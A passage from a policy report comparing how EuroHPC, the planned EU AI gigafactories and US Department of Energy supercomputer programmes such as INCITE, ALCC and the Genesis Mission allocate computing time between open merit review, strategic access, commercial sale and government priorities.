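| 5 | 7 | 40 million | 0 |

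The first two requests use up the supply. The third passed the threshold but gets nothing, and the other two fell below it and would have been rejected even without competition. EuroHPC calls this 60 percent oversubscription, dividing the 120 million hours it could not supply by the 200 million requested. Observatories instead divide the time requested by the time available, which gives a ratio of 2.5:1, or 1.9:1 if only the requests that passed the threshold count.

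The panel could have spread the loss by giving each of the top three projects about 53 percent of its request, if each could still produce something useful with that much time.

Small changes in the requests would also have changed the outcome. If the second project had asked for 50 million hours instead of 60 million, 10 million would have been left over. The third project could have used them only by shrinking to a seventh of its size. The fourth needed 10 million, but its grade was too low. A facility with a quality threshold must sometimes choose between cutting a good project drastically and leaving time unallocated.

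Applicants request a particular section of a particular machine, so each section has its own queue. A project graded 12 can therefore win time on one computer while a project graded 14 loses on another. This is sensible when software runs well on only one type of chip, but it rewards applicants for guessing where competition will be weak.

### Demand and awards

Meštrović gives full figures for the Extreme Scale round of December 2022, in millions of core hours.

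| Part of machine | Offered | Requested | Awarded | Oversubscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo (Italy), GPU nodes | 189 | 464 | 200 | 2.5 |
| LUMI (Finland), GPU nodes | 689 | 1,753 | 689 | 2.5 |
| LUMI, ordinary processors | 827 | 1,071 | 759 | 1.3 |

Applicants received half of all the hours they requested, compared with 8 percent on Webb in its latest completed cycle. EuroHPC awarded slightly more time on Leonardo than it had offered. It left about 68 million core hours unallocated on LUMI's ordinary processors, even though requests exceeded the supply. Either the remaining proposals scored too low or they needed more hours than were left.

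Large minimum requests make such gaps likely. For the next Extreme Scale call, in 2023, EuroHPC set the minimum at about a tenth of the time available on each part of a machine, so at most about ten projects could win time on each part. Even the Regular competition allowed very large awards, according to the overview from late 2025. It offered 527,040 node hours on JUPITER, the exascale computer in Germany, with a maximum of 220,000 per project, so two projects could have taken more than 80 percent. On the GPU section of MareNostrum 5, in Spain, one project could request all 100,000 node hours.

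Reviewer error matters more when so few projects win time. Patat's work at ESO suggests that a second panel would replace many of the first panel's choices. At a telescope with hundreds of projects, these changes roughly even out between fields and countries, but when two or three projects fill a machine, one reviewer's misjudgement could redirect a third of a year's computing time. A shared AI facility that hosted large training runs would have the same problem.

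EuroHPC awarded 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects between December 2021, when its machines opened to users, and January 2026, according to Axner. The average is about 62,000 node hours per project, but awards range from short software tests to projects many times that size.

EuroHPC's early statistics show more about which fields won time than about which countries did. In the Regular rounds from December 2021 to November 2022, chemistry and materials science accounted for 33 percent of the winning projects, fundamental physics and astronomy for 28 percent, and Earth science for 1 percent, though Earth science reached 12 percent in the Extreme Scale round. LUMI, which is in Finland, supplied about half of the core hours in those Regular rounds, but this doesn't show how well Finnish scientists did, because a team in Portugal can also win time on it.

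The Regulation requires the Board to monitor how much of the EU's time goes to each participating state and each type of user. If the results look unbalanced, the Board may change the amounts for particular categories of user or activity, or pay for training and support. A weak computing community therefore gets help with applying, whereas the ESRF would give it an advantage in the ranking. Helping applicants protects the quality of the selected projects better but corrects imbalances more slowly. No state is guaranteed a minimum share of the EU's time, so a government that wants guaranteed hours must buy part of a machine.

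### Projects that skip the competition

The Regulation requires the Board to write special rules for projects "considered as strategic for the Union". These projects can receive free access time without entering a call. The preamble's examples include European genome and health data projects, the Human Brain Project and Destination Earth, which is building a detailed digital replica of the planet to simulate climate and extreme weather.

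Destination Earth has had strategic access since November 2022. *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024) grants it 5 percent of EuroHPC's time for 2025 and 2026 on LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5, MeluXina in Luxembourg and, from its opening to users, JUPITER. EuroHPC holds half the time on LUMI, so Destination Earth gets 2.5 percent of that machine's total time.

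The 5 percent is half of the 10 percent ceiling EuroHPC sets for strategic projects. The decision attributes the ceiling to the Regulation, but the Regulation's article on strategic access contains no such number. The ceiling presumably comes from the Board's own rules, in which case the Board could raise it. Destination Earth could use the other half until EuroHPC accepted another strategic project on the same machines. In return, the Board can reduce Destination Earth's allocation if it leaves time unused.

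EuroHPC's executive director received the Destination Earth request on 1 October 2024, assessed its relevance and passed it to the European Commission. After the Commission agreed that the project was strategic, the executive director assessed the technical side, and the Board endorsed the result on 27 November. The process took eight weeks, compared with six months for an Extreme Scale proposal. Scientific reviewers never had to compare Destination Earth with the projects whose hours it would take. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* records that in October 2026 the Board endorsed access for another two years.

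From 2023 to 2025, Destination Earth used 6.5 million node hours on ordinary processors and 4.2 million on GPUs, according to a EuroHPC JU presentation. The total is about 7 percent of the node hours that EuroHPC had awarded to all projects by January 2026. GPU hours are scarcer. The Regular competition in late 2025 offered about 1.6 million GPU node hours across all machines, so Destination Earth's GPU use over the three years equaled about two and a half such rounds.

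The case for exempting the project from competition is that a forecasting system needs a steady supply of computing time for many years, while EuroHPC's competitions award time for one year at a time. ECMWF's *Harnessing EuroHPC to build digital twins of the Earth* calls the work "only made possible through the strategic access", but ECMWF is the weather centre that helps run the project, so it has an interest in that conclusion. A competition for multi-year awards could provide the same stability while still requiring the project to compete.

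An AI project has since used the route as well. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a consortium building open language models for Europe, announced in December 2025 that it had received more than 10 million GPU hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5. It described itself as the first AI project with strategic access at several EuroHPC centres. At four GPUs per node, 10 million GPU hours equal 2.5 million node hours, again more than an entire Regular round offered on GPUs. If the award came from the same reserve, it should have ended Destination Earth's claim to the spare half on those four machines.

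OpenEuroLLM had already won time in open competition before it received 10 million GPU hours as a strategic project. In May 2025, it reported an award of 1.5 million GPU hours on LUMI from Finland's own call for large projects. That makes it a better candidate than a project that no panel had ever selected, although it doesn't show that reviewers would have given it the larger amount.

In WLCG's *Summary of the EU meeting*, particle physicists list strategic access as a long-term aim. They plan to pursue it through national members of the Governing Board and senior Commission officials, while also submitting ordinary proposals. There is nothing improper about this, but it shows that scientists who want strategic status need to win over officials as well as improve their proposals, as they would for a peer-reviewed competition.

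Strategic projects are one of several reservations within the EU's share. EuroHPC may also sell up to 20 percent of its time to companies at market prices, and up to 25 percent may go to AI for science, according to EuroHPC JU (2025). Suppose one of the largest machines runs for 100 hours, of which EuroHPC controls 50. If all three uses reached their ceilings, strategic projects would take 5 hours, paying companies 10 and AI for science 12.5. That would leave 22.5 hours for every other use of the EU's share, including the Regular and Extreme Scale competitions. The ceilings are not targets, and the AI category has its own expert evaluation. But EuroHPC could reach all three ceilings and still call itself merit-based, even though general merit competition would cover less than half of the time it controls.

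### Emergencies, security and defence

A separate provision gives the EU a much stronger claim. At the EU's request, the executive director "shall grant" direct access to projects that the EU considers essential for health, climate or other emergency services, for managing a crisis, or for its security and defence. This wording gives the executive director no obvious right to refuse. The Board sets the practical conditions in advance but does not have to approve each case.

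The Council of the European Union wanted EuroHPC supercomputers to focus on civilian applications, but the relevant article explicitly exempts direct access, so defence work is lawful when the EU calls it essential. CERN and ITER, by contrast, allow only civilian work.

The preamble cites the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers used supercomputers to search for treatments and predict the spread of the virus. Few people would object to delaying a galaxy simulation for such work. The defence clause is harder to assess because the EU itself decides what counts as essential, and the article sets no limit on the hours. The clause appears in an article about the EU's own access time, which suggests that it doesn't affect host countries' shares. An urgent request could still displace many scientists who had won their hours in competition.

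Emergency grants are also harder to track than strategic ones. Destination Earth's allocation is public because the Board voted on it and EuroHPC published the decision. A defence project could get time without a vote or a published decision, so outsiders can't tell from the published decisions how often the EU has used this power. If governments gave a shared AI facility a similar clause, its partners would want at least a confidential count of the hours used under it.

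### The Board and the experts' ranking

The Board still votes regularly on the results of peer review. In July 2026 it approved the selections from the twelfth Regular round, and in November those from the eighth Extreme Scale round. In principle, officials could change the selections when the Board votes.

The Regulation explicitly allows the Board to depart from an expert ranking only for the research and development grants that EuroHPC also awards, in justified cases, to keep the set of funded projects coherent. Each participating state can also veto the use of its own money for applicants on its territory. These powers apply to funding for projects such as new software or processors. For computing time, the Regulation makes fair and transparent peer review the guiding principle, with the strategic and emergency routes as exceptions.

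The Board is not known to have reordered a list of requests for computing time. This is reassuring but weak evidence that it leaves the rankings alone, because outsiders could spot a change only by comparing the experts' ranking with the final awards. The Board also has little need to interfere, because if enough members badly want a project to run, they can lawfully and publicly support it as strategic. A visible, capped exception is probably healthier than pressure on reviewers, provided that the cap holds.

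### Checking how the time was used

The host that operates each EuroHPC computer also has its own users to satisfy. It could cheat EuroHPC by running national jobs in the EU's hours or by giving EuroHPC's users the less convenient slots. The Regulation therefore requires each host to sign a contract that specifies how to count access time. The host must set up a certified audit of the operating costs and the hours users receive. By 31 January each year, it must send the Board an audit report and data on the previous year's use.

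The contract gives the Court of Justice of the European Union jurisdiction over disputes between the two sides, and the court's rulings bind the member states. Rival powers share no such court, so a similar arrangement between them would be much harder to trust. A government that hosted a joint AI facility outside the EU could withhold its partners' hours and ignore the audit.

Individual users have lighter obligations. They must acknowledge EuroHPC in their publications, help to publicise the results, and submit a final report within three months of finishing. Most must also share their findings openly, although small companies doing private research are exempt. New users of Vega, EuroHPC's computer in Slovenia, need a signed data protection agreement and a personal cryptographic key before they can log in, according to HPC Vega's *EuroHPC Access*. At Discoverer, the operational manager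 watches for violations and can revoke a user's access.

An audit can show that a project received the 60 million hours it was due, but not that it ran the calculations described in its proposal. The host must also protect trade secrets and personal data, which limits how closely it can inspect users' work. For most science, counting hours is enough, because a team that wastes its time or works on something else will have little to publish. A company training an AI model in secret wouldn't have to publish anything, so a facility that needed to know what its users were running would have to inspect the jobs as well as count the hours.

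## EU AI gigafactories: the same rule applied to AI computing

In 2024 EuroHPC offered AI users a much faster way to get time on its supercomputers than its ordinary competitions. EuroHPC divides access time according to who provides the money, and the EU has since extended that rule to AI gigafactories, which would be much larger computing centres. Private consortia would build them and pay most of the cost, so most of the computing time would be private too.

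### Faster access for AI projects

An Extreme Scale request takes six months to review, which is a long time for a company developing AI models. In its 2024 call for AI and data-intensive applications, EuroHPC JU promised computing time within a month of each deadline. Technical reviewers and experts still checked every proposal against the usual three criteria, but EuroHPC JU awarded time to those that passed in the order they arrived, without ranking them.

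Suppose a round offers 1 million GPU hours, the pass mark is 10 out of 15, and three proposals each ask for 500,000 hours. If the first two to arrive score 10 and 11 and the third scores 15, the first two get all the hours. Ranking by score would have funded the proposals that scored 15 and 11.

The real loss of quality is probably smaller than in this example, because expert rankings are so uncertain. Order of arrival is also hard to manipulate, since an official can't easily move a favoured project up a queue of time-stamped applications. But ranking by arrival is less fair than drawing lots, because it rewards applicants who have the staff to finish a proposal early.

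EuroHPC now has several access modes for AI. The modes for companies are part of its AI Factories, a network of 19 supercomputing centres with support services for AI users. The table combines slides from IT4Innovations and Cordova Morey.

| Access mode | GPU hours | Longest award | Review time | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 | 3 months | 2 working days | technical feasibility |
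| Fast Lane | 10,000–50,000 | 3 months | 4 working days | technical feasibility |
| Large Scale | 50,000–2,400,000 | 12 months | 2 weeks | feasibility and expert evaluation |
| AI for Science | fixed amounts | 12 months | 1 month | feasibility and expert evaluation |

Large Scale has two deadlines a month, according to EuroHPC JU, and the science mode had six in 2026. The ordinary competitions have two deadlines a year.

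EuroHPC reserves its experts for awards where a mistake would waste a lot of computing time. A Playground award could keep eight GPUs running for 26 days, so little is lost if the project fails. The largest Large Scale award could keep 274 GPUs running for a year, and two weeks is a short time to judge a request of that size. Figures on how many companies use each mode are hard to find, so it isn't clear how often a good project loses out because it arrived late.

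### Public money and public time

The AI Factories can develop mainly mid-sized models, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026). The Regulation therefore created a legal framework for gigafactories with at least three to four times as many advanced processors. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) require a completed medium-sized facility to have the equivalent of at least 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and a large one at least 100,000. JUPITER, the most powerful AI Factory, has about 24,000.

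Article 12b of the Regulation caps the Union's contribution at 17 percent of the cost of the computing infrastructure. One or more participating states must at least match it, and the consortium pays the rest as well as the running costs. The Union and the states receive access time in proportion to what each pays. The Union's share of a gigafactory will be much smaller than its share of EuroHPC's largest supercomputers can be, since it can pay half the cost of those.

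The Union can either invest in the machines or promise to buy computing time worth up to 17 percent of their cost. EuroHPC chose to buy time in its first tender. In draft slides from 2025, EuroHPC had proposed grants covering up to 35 percent, from the Union and the states combined. The public contribution is almost the same size under the new plan, but the consortium has to raise the money first, and governments pay over five years once the facility is running.

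EuroHPC's Governing Board sets the conditions for using the Union's time. Under Regulation 2026/150, the rule on where users may be based is much the same as for the supercomputers. Access is free for public bodies, and for small and growing companies working on their own innovation projects. The Board must reserve resources for Union-funded research and give that research scheduling priority. It must also write special rules for projects that are strategic for the Union or related to security.

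Article 12b doesn't limit the time for any of these purposes. The Board could adopt the 10 percent limit it uses for strategic projects on the supercomputers, or set a higher one. The article also doesn't require peer review of ordinary applications for the Union's hours, or specify how participating states should award their own hours.

### Who controls the other 66 percent

Suppose a gigafactory's computing infrastructure costs 4 billion euros, and the Union and the host state each invest 680 million, or 17 percent. The time would divide as follows:

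| Share of time | Holder | Who chooses the users | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | European Union | EuroHPC, under the Board's conditions | eligibility, reserved capacity, strategic and security rules |
| 17% | host state | the state | its own rules and its agreement with EuroHPC |
| 66% | consortium | the consortium | commercial contracts, user screening, approval of some foreign customers |

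The consortium can sell its 66 percent to the highest-paying customers, and no panel compares their projects. EuroHPC JU's specifications let the consortium sign up hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, as major long-term customers. A hyperscaler can run its part of the capacity and resell it to its own users, and many of the rules meant to keep the facility under European control don't apply to the services it provides this way.

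If governments buy time instead of investing, as in the current tender, a sum equal to 17 percent of the infrastructure's cost will probably buy much less than 17 percent of the hours, because the price of an hour also has to cover electricity, staff, software and profit. A facility with 100,000 chips running for five years would supply 4.38 billion chip hours. At an illustrative price of 2 euros an hour, the Union's 680 million euros would buy 340 million hours, or 7.8 percent. The host state's matching purchase would bring the governments' share to 15.5 percent, leaving the consortium with 84.5 percent.

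Governments would get 34 percent of the computing time only if they paid about 91 cents an hour, which would cover only the machines. They knew that buying time would cost more than buying chips. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), a note on the negotiations, explains that they defined the purchase by its value to account for operating costs and avoid burdening the consortia. EuroHPC expects large discounts in return for its early commitment, so bidders may offer a low price, but other customers would have to make up any loss.

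The budget could reduce the public share further. In the first phase, the Union will pay at most 100 million euros for each medium-sized facility and 200 million for each large one. If a second phase goes ahead, the maximum for a medium-sized facility rises to 500 million in total, which is 12.5 percent of a 4-billion-euro machine. A state can buy more time than the Union does, but the extra spending must comply with EU limits on subsidies.

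Governments also won't use all their time to develop models. Half of their first purchase at a medium-sized facility, and 40 percent at a large one, is for ready-made services, such as access to models the facility already hosts. These services are meant mainly for public administrations and small companies. They may well be useful, but they leave less time for researchers who want to train new models.

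### Political approval without an expert panel

Each gigafactory must have a public governance body, made up of representatives of the European Commission and the participating states that help fund it. The consortium manages the facility, but under Regulation 2026/150 it needs the body's approval for access agreements with entities from third countries if those agreements "might raise concerns" about the Union's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. It also needs approval for major changes in ownership or finances and for any significant change in the facility's strategic purpose.

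These are political decisions, and Article 12b doesn't require an expert panel for them. It requires independent experts only for choosing the consortia, along with a financial institution to check their business plans. The governance body could ask scientists for advice but doesn't have to. Article 12b also leaves the body's working arrangements to each facility's contract, including whether one state could block an agreement that the others support.

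Officials can reasonably judge whether a foreign customer threatens European interests, since AI researchers could not settle that by grading proposals. But the officials depend on the consortium to tell them which customers might be a concern, and a consortium that needs revenue has a reason to see a large foreign contract as harmless. EuroHPC JU's specifications require the consortium to screen users across the whole facility, including the customers of any hyperscaler. The governance body monitors who uses the facility and how well the screening works, but if it finds a weakness, the only response set out in the specifications is that it may suggest further measures.

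The approval rule is closer to a permission decision than anything in EuroHPC's ordinary review, but it depends on who the user is rather than what the workload does. An American company might need approval to run a harmless weather model, while a European company training a dangerous model would not. Article 12b doesn't require the governance body to assess what a model can do, though the EU's AI Act still applies.

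It is also unclear what counts as a significant change of strategic purpose. If a facility that served hundreds of European companies began working only for one army, the consortium would presumably need approval. But if one customer's share of the computing time rose gradually from 30 to 60 percent, the consortium could argue that the purpose had not changed.

### Free time for open frontier models

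Regulation 2026/150 provides for one open competition. The Union may give free access time to European projects that develop "open-frontier AI models", and EuroHPC must select the projects through a Union-wide competition. The time can come from AI Factories as well as gigafactories, and member states can add some of their own. In return, the winners must make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe.

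This competition is the closest thing to merit review in the article, although the article doesn't specify selection criteria or how much time the winners should get. In the example above, the Union's share of 340 million hours over five years comes to 68 million a year. A training run on 10,000 chips for 90 days would use 21.6 million hours, nearly a third of that, so the Union could support about three such projects a year if it gave no time to anyone else.

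Such a run would be harder to schedule than to fund. The Union's hours are equivalent to about 7,800 chips running continuously, so the consortium would have to lend the project more than the Union's share for three months and take the hours back later. Under EuroHPC JU's specifications, consortia have to provide a single undivided block for exceptionally heavy workloads only on a best-efforts basis. A commercial customer with a firm contract for the same weeks could therefore delay a project that had won the competition.

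Requiring winners to share their models is sensible for publicly funded research, and it helps users who could never afford such a run themselves. But if a model has dangerous abilities, this requirement raises the same problem as CERN's publication rule, so reviewers would need to consider that risk before awarding time.

### Bidding and the dispute over access

EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) announced the tender on 30 July. EuroHPC wants four medium-sized gigafactories and three large ones, and bids were originally due on 12 November. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the EU had received no bids and had extended the deadline to 3 December. The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and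 many serious bidders probably planned to use that time.

Governments have also needed more time. On 5 November EuroHPC moved the bid deadline for medium-sized facilities to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bids for large facilities were still due on 3 December. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that the Portuguese bid has up to 200 million euros of public money for computing time, which EuroHPC would match. That is the full first-phase amount for a large facility.

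According to Agence Europe, EuroHPC expected in July to choose the winners in early 2027. The facilities have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to start operating. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target. Medium-sized facilities could easily miss that target, since a contract signed in mid-2027 would give them until the end of 2028.

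Supporters see the gigafactories as a way to reduce Europe's dependence on others. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, called access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity" (Quartz, 2026). The Commission expects the gigafactories and the existing AI Factories together to more than double the EU's AI computing capacity. It has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, was more sceptical and noted that the chips would still be American and that the EU had committed only about 1 billion euros. Another 4 billion depends on the EU budget after 2027.

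Critics worry more about who will use the privately held time. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that the customers large enough to make the facilities profitable probably include the foreign companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. EuroHPC asks bidders to plan for a wider European customer base over time, but a consortium that has signed long contracts with hyperscalers may have little capacity left when demand from European companies grows.

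EAIF (2026), a European AI association, had asked in March for a stricter rule that would reserve gigafactory capacity for European organisations, with priority for start-ups, small companies and research institutes. Any use by non-EU organisations would need prior approval and would have to serve European strategic interests. EuroHPC's tender requires approval only for foreign agreements that might raise concerns, so the consortium can accept other foreign customers without showing that Europe benefits.

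European demand may be too weak for EAIF's rule to work. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose* (2025) concluded that only leading AI labs could generate the heavy workloads the gigafactories are meant for, and that Europe had just one, Mistral. It recommended serving many smaller customers instead. If those customers were too few to fill the machines, a consortium bound by EAIF's rule would have to leave chips idle, and governments would probably need to buy far more of the time.

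## US Department of Energy supercomputers: open competition beside government priorities

The US Department of Energy (DOE) offers more than half the time on Frontier and Aurora, its two largest open supercomputers, to scientists from any country, whoever funds them. DOE's national laboratories run both machines, Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne near Chicago. The department makes this offer even though it has no partner governments to satisfy and has plenty of its own work for its leading supercomputers in energy, science and nuclear weapons.

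### Three routes to the same machines

INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) is the open competition. A second programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), favours work that matches the department's mission. The directors of the two computing centres award the remaining hours as discretionary time.

The table takes the current division of time from *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026), INCITE's policies from INCITE (2024), and ALCC's terms from the Department of Energy's *Call for Proposals*. The discretionary hours are estimated from INCITE's hours.

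| Route | Share of time | Main test | Who selects | Node-hours on Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | up to 60% | scientific impact, and need for a machine this large | managers of the two centres | 37 million awarded for 2026 |
| ALCC | 10–30% | research quality and fit with DOE and national priorities | DOE officials | 20 million offered for July 2026 to June 2027 |
| Discretionary | up to 10% | strategic value and feasibility | centre directors | about 6 million a year |

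The Department of Energy (DOE) once planned to allocate more of its supercomputer time through open competition. INCITE began in 2004 with 10 percent of the computing time at DOE's Office of Science. An early DOE policy document proposed giving it at least 80 percent of the hours on the large machines then being planned. By 2009 the Office of Science had settled on 60 to 85 percent for INCITE and 5 to 30 percent for ALCC, with a DOE official setting ALCC's exact share. INCITE now gets at most 60 percent. A government can shrink an open competition by reducing its share of computing time, without changing any reviewer's rankings.

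NERSC, DOE's computing centre in Berkeley, gives priority to the department's own programmes. DOE's *Accessing ASCR Facilities* lists 80 percent of NERSC's time for research that advances the Office of Science's mission, 10 percent for ALCC and 10 percent for the centre's reserve.

### How INCITE chooses

As well as proposing good science, INCITE applicants must show that their work is too demanding for other computers, so even an excellent project doesn't qualify if it could run on a university cluster. INCITE steers requests for less than a fifth of the average award towards the other two routes, unless applicants make a strong case for using a leadership machine. On Frontier in 2026, that threshold would have been about 150,000 node-hours.

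One primary and two secondary reviewers read each proposal, and panels for each field then meet to rate and rank the proposals. Computing experts from both centres separately check whether the software can run efficiently at the planned scale. An awards committee of the INCITE manager and the centres' directors and senior managers combines the results. It can cut the hours requested, as Canada's computing centres do. Applicants can appeal procedural or clerical errors by the committee, but not the scientific judgement.

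INCITE calls potential impact the "predominant determinant" of awards, but the committee may also weigh "additional considerations". The 2024 policy gave one example, promoting supercomputing among underrepresented communities. Berrill and colleagues kept "additional considerations" in 2026 but gave no example, so applicants don't know what else might count.

For 2026, 109 reviewers assessed 142 proposals, and 75 projects received computing time. Of the 20 proposals to renew existing projects, 19 succeeded, compared with 56 of the 122 proposals for new ones.

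| Machine | Node-hours requested | Node-hours awarded | Oversubscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 82 million | 37 million | 2.2 |
| Aurora | 53 million | 29.3 million | 1.8 |
| Polaris (a smaller machine at Argonne) | 6.9 million | 2.45 million | 2.8 |

Applicants received almost half the hours they requested, about the same proportion as in EuroHPC's Extreme Scale round. Having to justify using a very large machine probably discourages many people from applying. Even so, reviewers considered about 125 proposals (88 percent) meritorious, and some 50 of those got nothing.

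INCITE also sets aside 10 percent of its time for researchers who earned their doctorates within the past ten years and have never led an INCITE project. They won 16 percent in 2026. European astronomers also exceed their guaranteed minimum on Webb, and they do so without help. The evidence that INCITE's early-career researchers would do the same is weaker. INCITE tells its panels to ignore career stage, but its management then considers the worthwhile early-career proposals separately, so some of them may have needed that help.

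Companies that pay to do confidential commercial work on the department's supercomputers must go through the same peer review as other applicants, whereas EuroHPC can sell them time without it.

### The department's veto and the banned subjects

According to Berrill and colleagues, every INCITE project is "subject to DOE approval". The department can therefore refuse a project that the panels ranked first, though it isn't clear how often, if ever, it has done so.

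The centres also bar users from bringing classified material, or information about developing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, onto Frontier or Aurora. The ban applies however highly a proposal ranks, so INCITE does decide, to a small extent, what to permit as well as what to prioritise. But the ban covers the information a project uses, and the centres rely on applicants to declare anything sensitive.

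One of the 2026 awards shows how INCITE's review differs from reviewing an AI model. Oak Ridge's computing centre (OLCF, 2026) reports that a University of Chicago team won 550,000 node-hours on Aurora to explore designing new proteins from written prompts. This is ordinary, useful biology, but a method that designs helpful proteins might also help someone design harmful ones. INCITE's listed criteria cover merit, method, team and resources, not what else the finished model could do.

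### ALCC: the same reviewers' advice, a different decision

ALCC supports risky research with a large potential payoff in areas close to the department's mission, work that responds to national emergencies, and projects that bring in new users. Applicants don't need DOE funding. Outside scientists and computing experts review the proposals, but a working group of DOE programme managers and the leaders of the department's computing office chooses the projects. According to the department's *Proposal Submission Information*, the group bases its choices on reviewers' comments and on "agency/office priorities".

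Suppose reviewers grade a simulation of dark matter slightly above a model of a new battery material. INCITE's committee would need a reason to prefer the battery model. ALCC's working group could choose it because batteries are closer to the department's mission, and this would not overrule the reviewers, who only advise. Applicants know this before they apply, which is fairer than finding out after the proposals are ranked.

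In July 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) announced ALCC awards of more than 38 million node-hours to 56 projects, an average of about 680,000 each. For the year from July 2026 it offered about 40.5 million across four machines, slightly more than it had awarded in 2025. The department also began accepting requests for up to three years and dropped the preliminary round of proposals. Applications closed on 26 January, and decisions were due on 29 May.

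ALCC will also take back hours from slow users. Under the Department of Energy's *Allocation Reduction Information*, a project that has used less than 10 percent of its award by 1 November 2026 loses a quarter of its remaining hours. A team that had used 50,000 of its 1 million node-hours would lose 237,500. Projects that have used between 10 and 25 percent lose 15 percent of their remaining hours. The department makes another round of cuts in March and gives the recovered hours to other projects. At an AI facility, a similar rule would make it harder for a company to hold computing time just to keep it from a rival, though the company could avoid the penalty by running useless jobs.

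### Nuclear weapons work on separate machines

The department runs its nuclear weapons simulations on separate classified computers, under the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-independent agency within DOE. INCITE applicants could not request time on the largest of these, El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. AMD, which makes El Capitan's processors, describes it in *The Genesis Mission* as critical to national security and nuclear science. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that El Capitan was the most powerful machine on the public ranking of supercomputers until a Chinese system, LineShine, displaced it in June 2026.

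Separation suits both groups of users. Weapons scientists don't have to explain their plans to a panel of university professors, and astronomers don't risk losing their computing hours to an urgent weapons calculation. But INCITE's long record provides little evidence about whether merit review can withstand strategic pressure, because the department never entered its most strategic work in the competition. A government that joined a shared AI facility while keeping large data centres of its own could also withhold its most strategic work, leaving the facility's reviewers to compare the projects that mattered least to national power.

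### Fast review during the pandemic

INCITE and ALCC each take about four months to review proposals. In March 2020, the White House, the department and IBM set up the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, a much faster route to supercomputers for researchers working on the disease. Technology companies, universities, NASA and the national laboratories volunteered time on their machines. Researchers sent a short proposal through a single website instead of approaching each owner.

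A panel of scientists and computing specialists from the member organisations judged how much a project could help against the disease, whether it was feasible and whether it needed a large computer. Members then matched the approved projects with suitable machines. Decisions took days. The consortium supported more than 100 projects, from screening possible drugs to modelling how the virus spreads.

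The reviewers were fast partly because they had a single goal and never had to decide whether a drug search mattered more than a study of galaxies. The owners had also already agreed to give up the computing time. Reviewers of AI safety research could probably work as quickly if a facility had reserved computing time for it. They would be slower, and should be, if they also had to decide whether a powerful model was safe to train, since a mistake there could do far more harm than wasting computing time.

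The consortium's members could be generous because none of them would lose an advantage by lending a machine. They volunteered their help during an emergency that threatened all of them.

### The Genesis Mission and the new machines

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI to speed up research in science, energy and national security. The executive order, which the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood quotes on his website, calls for a platform that includes the national laboratories' supercomputers and can support training large models.

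The mission has not visibly cut the existing programmes' shares. INCITE still offers up to 60 percent of the time on Frontier and Aurora for 2027, and ALCC still gets 10 to 30 percent. INCITE has lost Polaris, the machine with the stiffest competition in 2026, but Polaris supplied less than 4 percent of the node-hours INCITE awarded that year. Applicants for 2027 were due to hear the results in November 2026, and their projects can start on 1 February.

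Genesis has had a much clearer effect on who can use new machines. Lux, an AI supercomputer at Oak Ridge with more than 4,000 GPUs, offers 3.5 million node-hours a year. OLCF dedicates half to the Genesis Mission and reserves the rest for paying users, including AMD, which invested in the machine alongside the department. This split leaves no hours for INCITE or ALCC.

Paying users must buy at least 175,000 node-hours per six-month period, enough to keep about 40 of Lux's 500 or so nodes busy. Five customers buying the minimum all year would fill the paid half, even if AMD used none of it for its own development and testing. OLCF doesn't describe any expert ranking for these customers. The paid half is a far larger share than the 10 percent ceiling on EuroHPC's strategic access, although Lux is only one fairly small computer.

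Open competition's share of the department's computing can thus shrink even if every INCITE user keeps the same number of hours. Suppose the department has 100 units of computing and INCITE awards 60 of them. If the department adds another 100 units on Lux's terms, INCITE still awards 60, which is now 30 percent of the total. The department has promised INCITE 60 percent of particular machines only, and it decides whether to extend that promise to the next one.

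Genesis also uses an existing machine, Aurora. *Genesis Mission*, from Argonne's computing centre (ALCF), lists it among the mission's resources, along with a service that lets researchers use large language models on the centre's computers. It isn't clear whether the time for Genesis work on Aurora comes out of ALCC's share, discretionary time or some other reserve. If it comes out of ALCC's share, scientists doing other work for the department will lose time before INCITE's users do.

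Much larger machines may follow. Argonne is developing two, Equinox and Solstice, with Nvidia and Oracle. In July 2026 it also asked industry and universities for advice on a national Genesis centre with 100,000 GPUs (Smith 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). That is about 25 times as many as Lux has, and two and a half times as many as Frontier. The terms for Discovery, Frontier's planned successor, should reveal more about the department's intentions than Lux does. If Discovery keeps the present division of time, Lux will look like an exception made for AI. If the department instead reserves half of Discovery for Genesis, open competition will no longer allocate most of the computing time on Oak Ridge's main machine.

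### Genesis grants and the supply of computing

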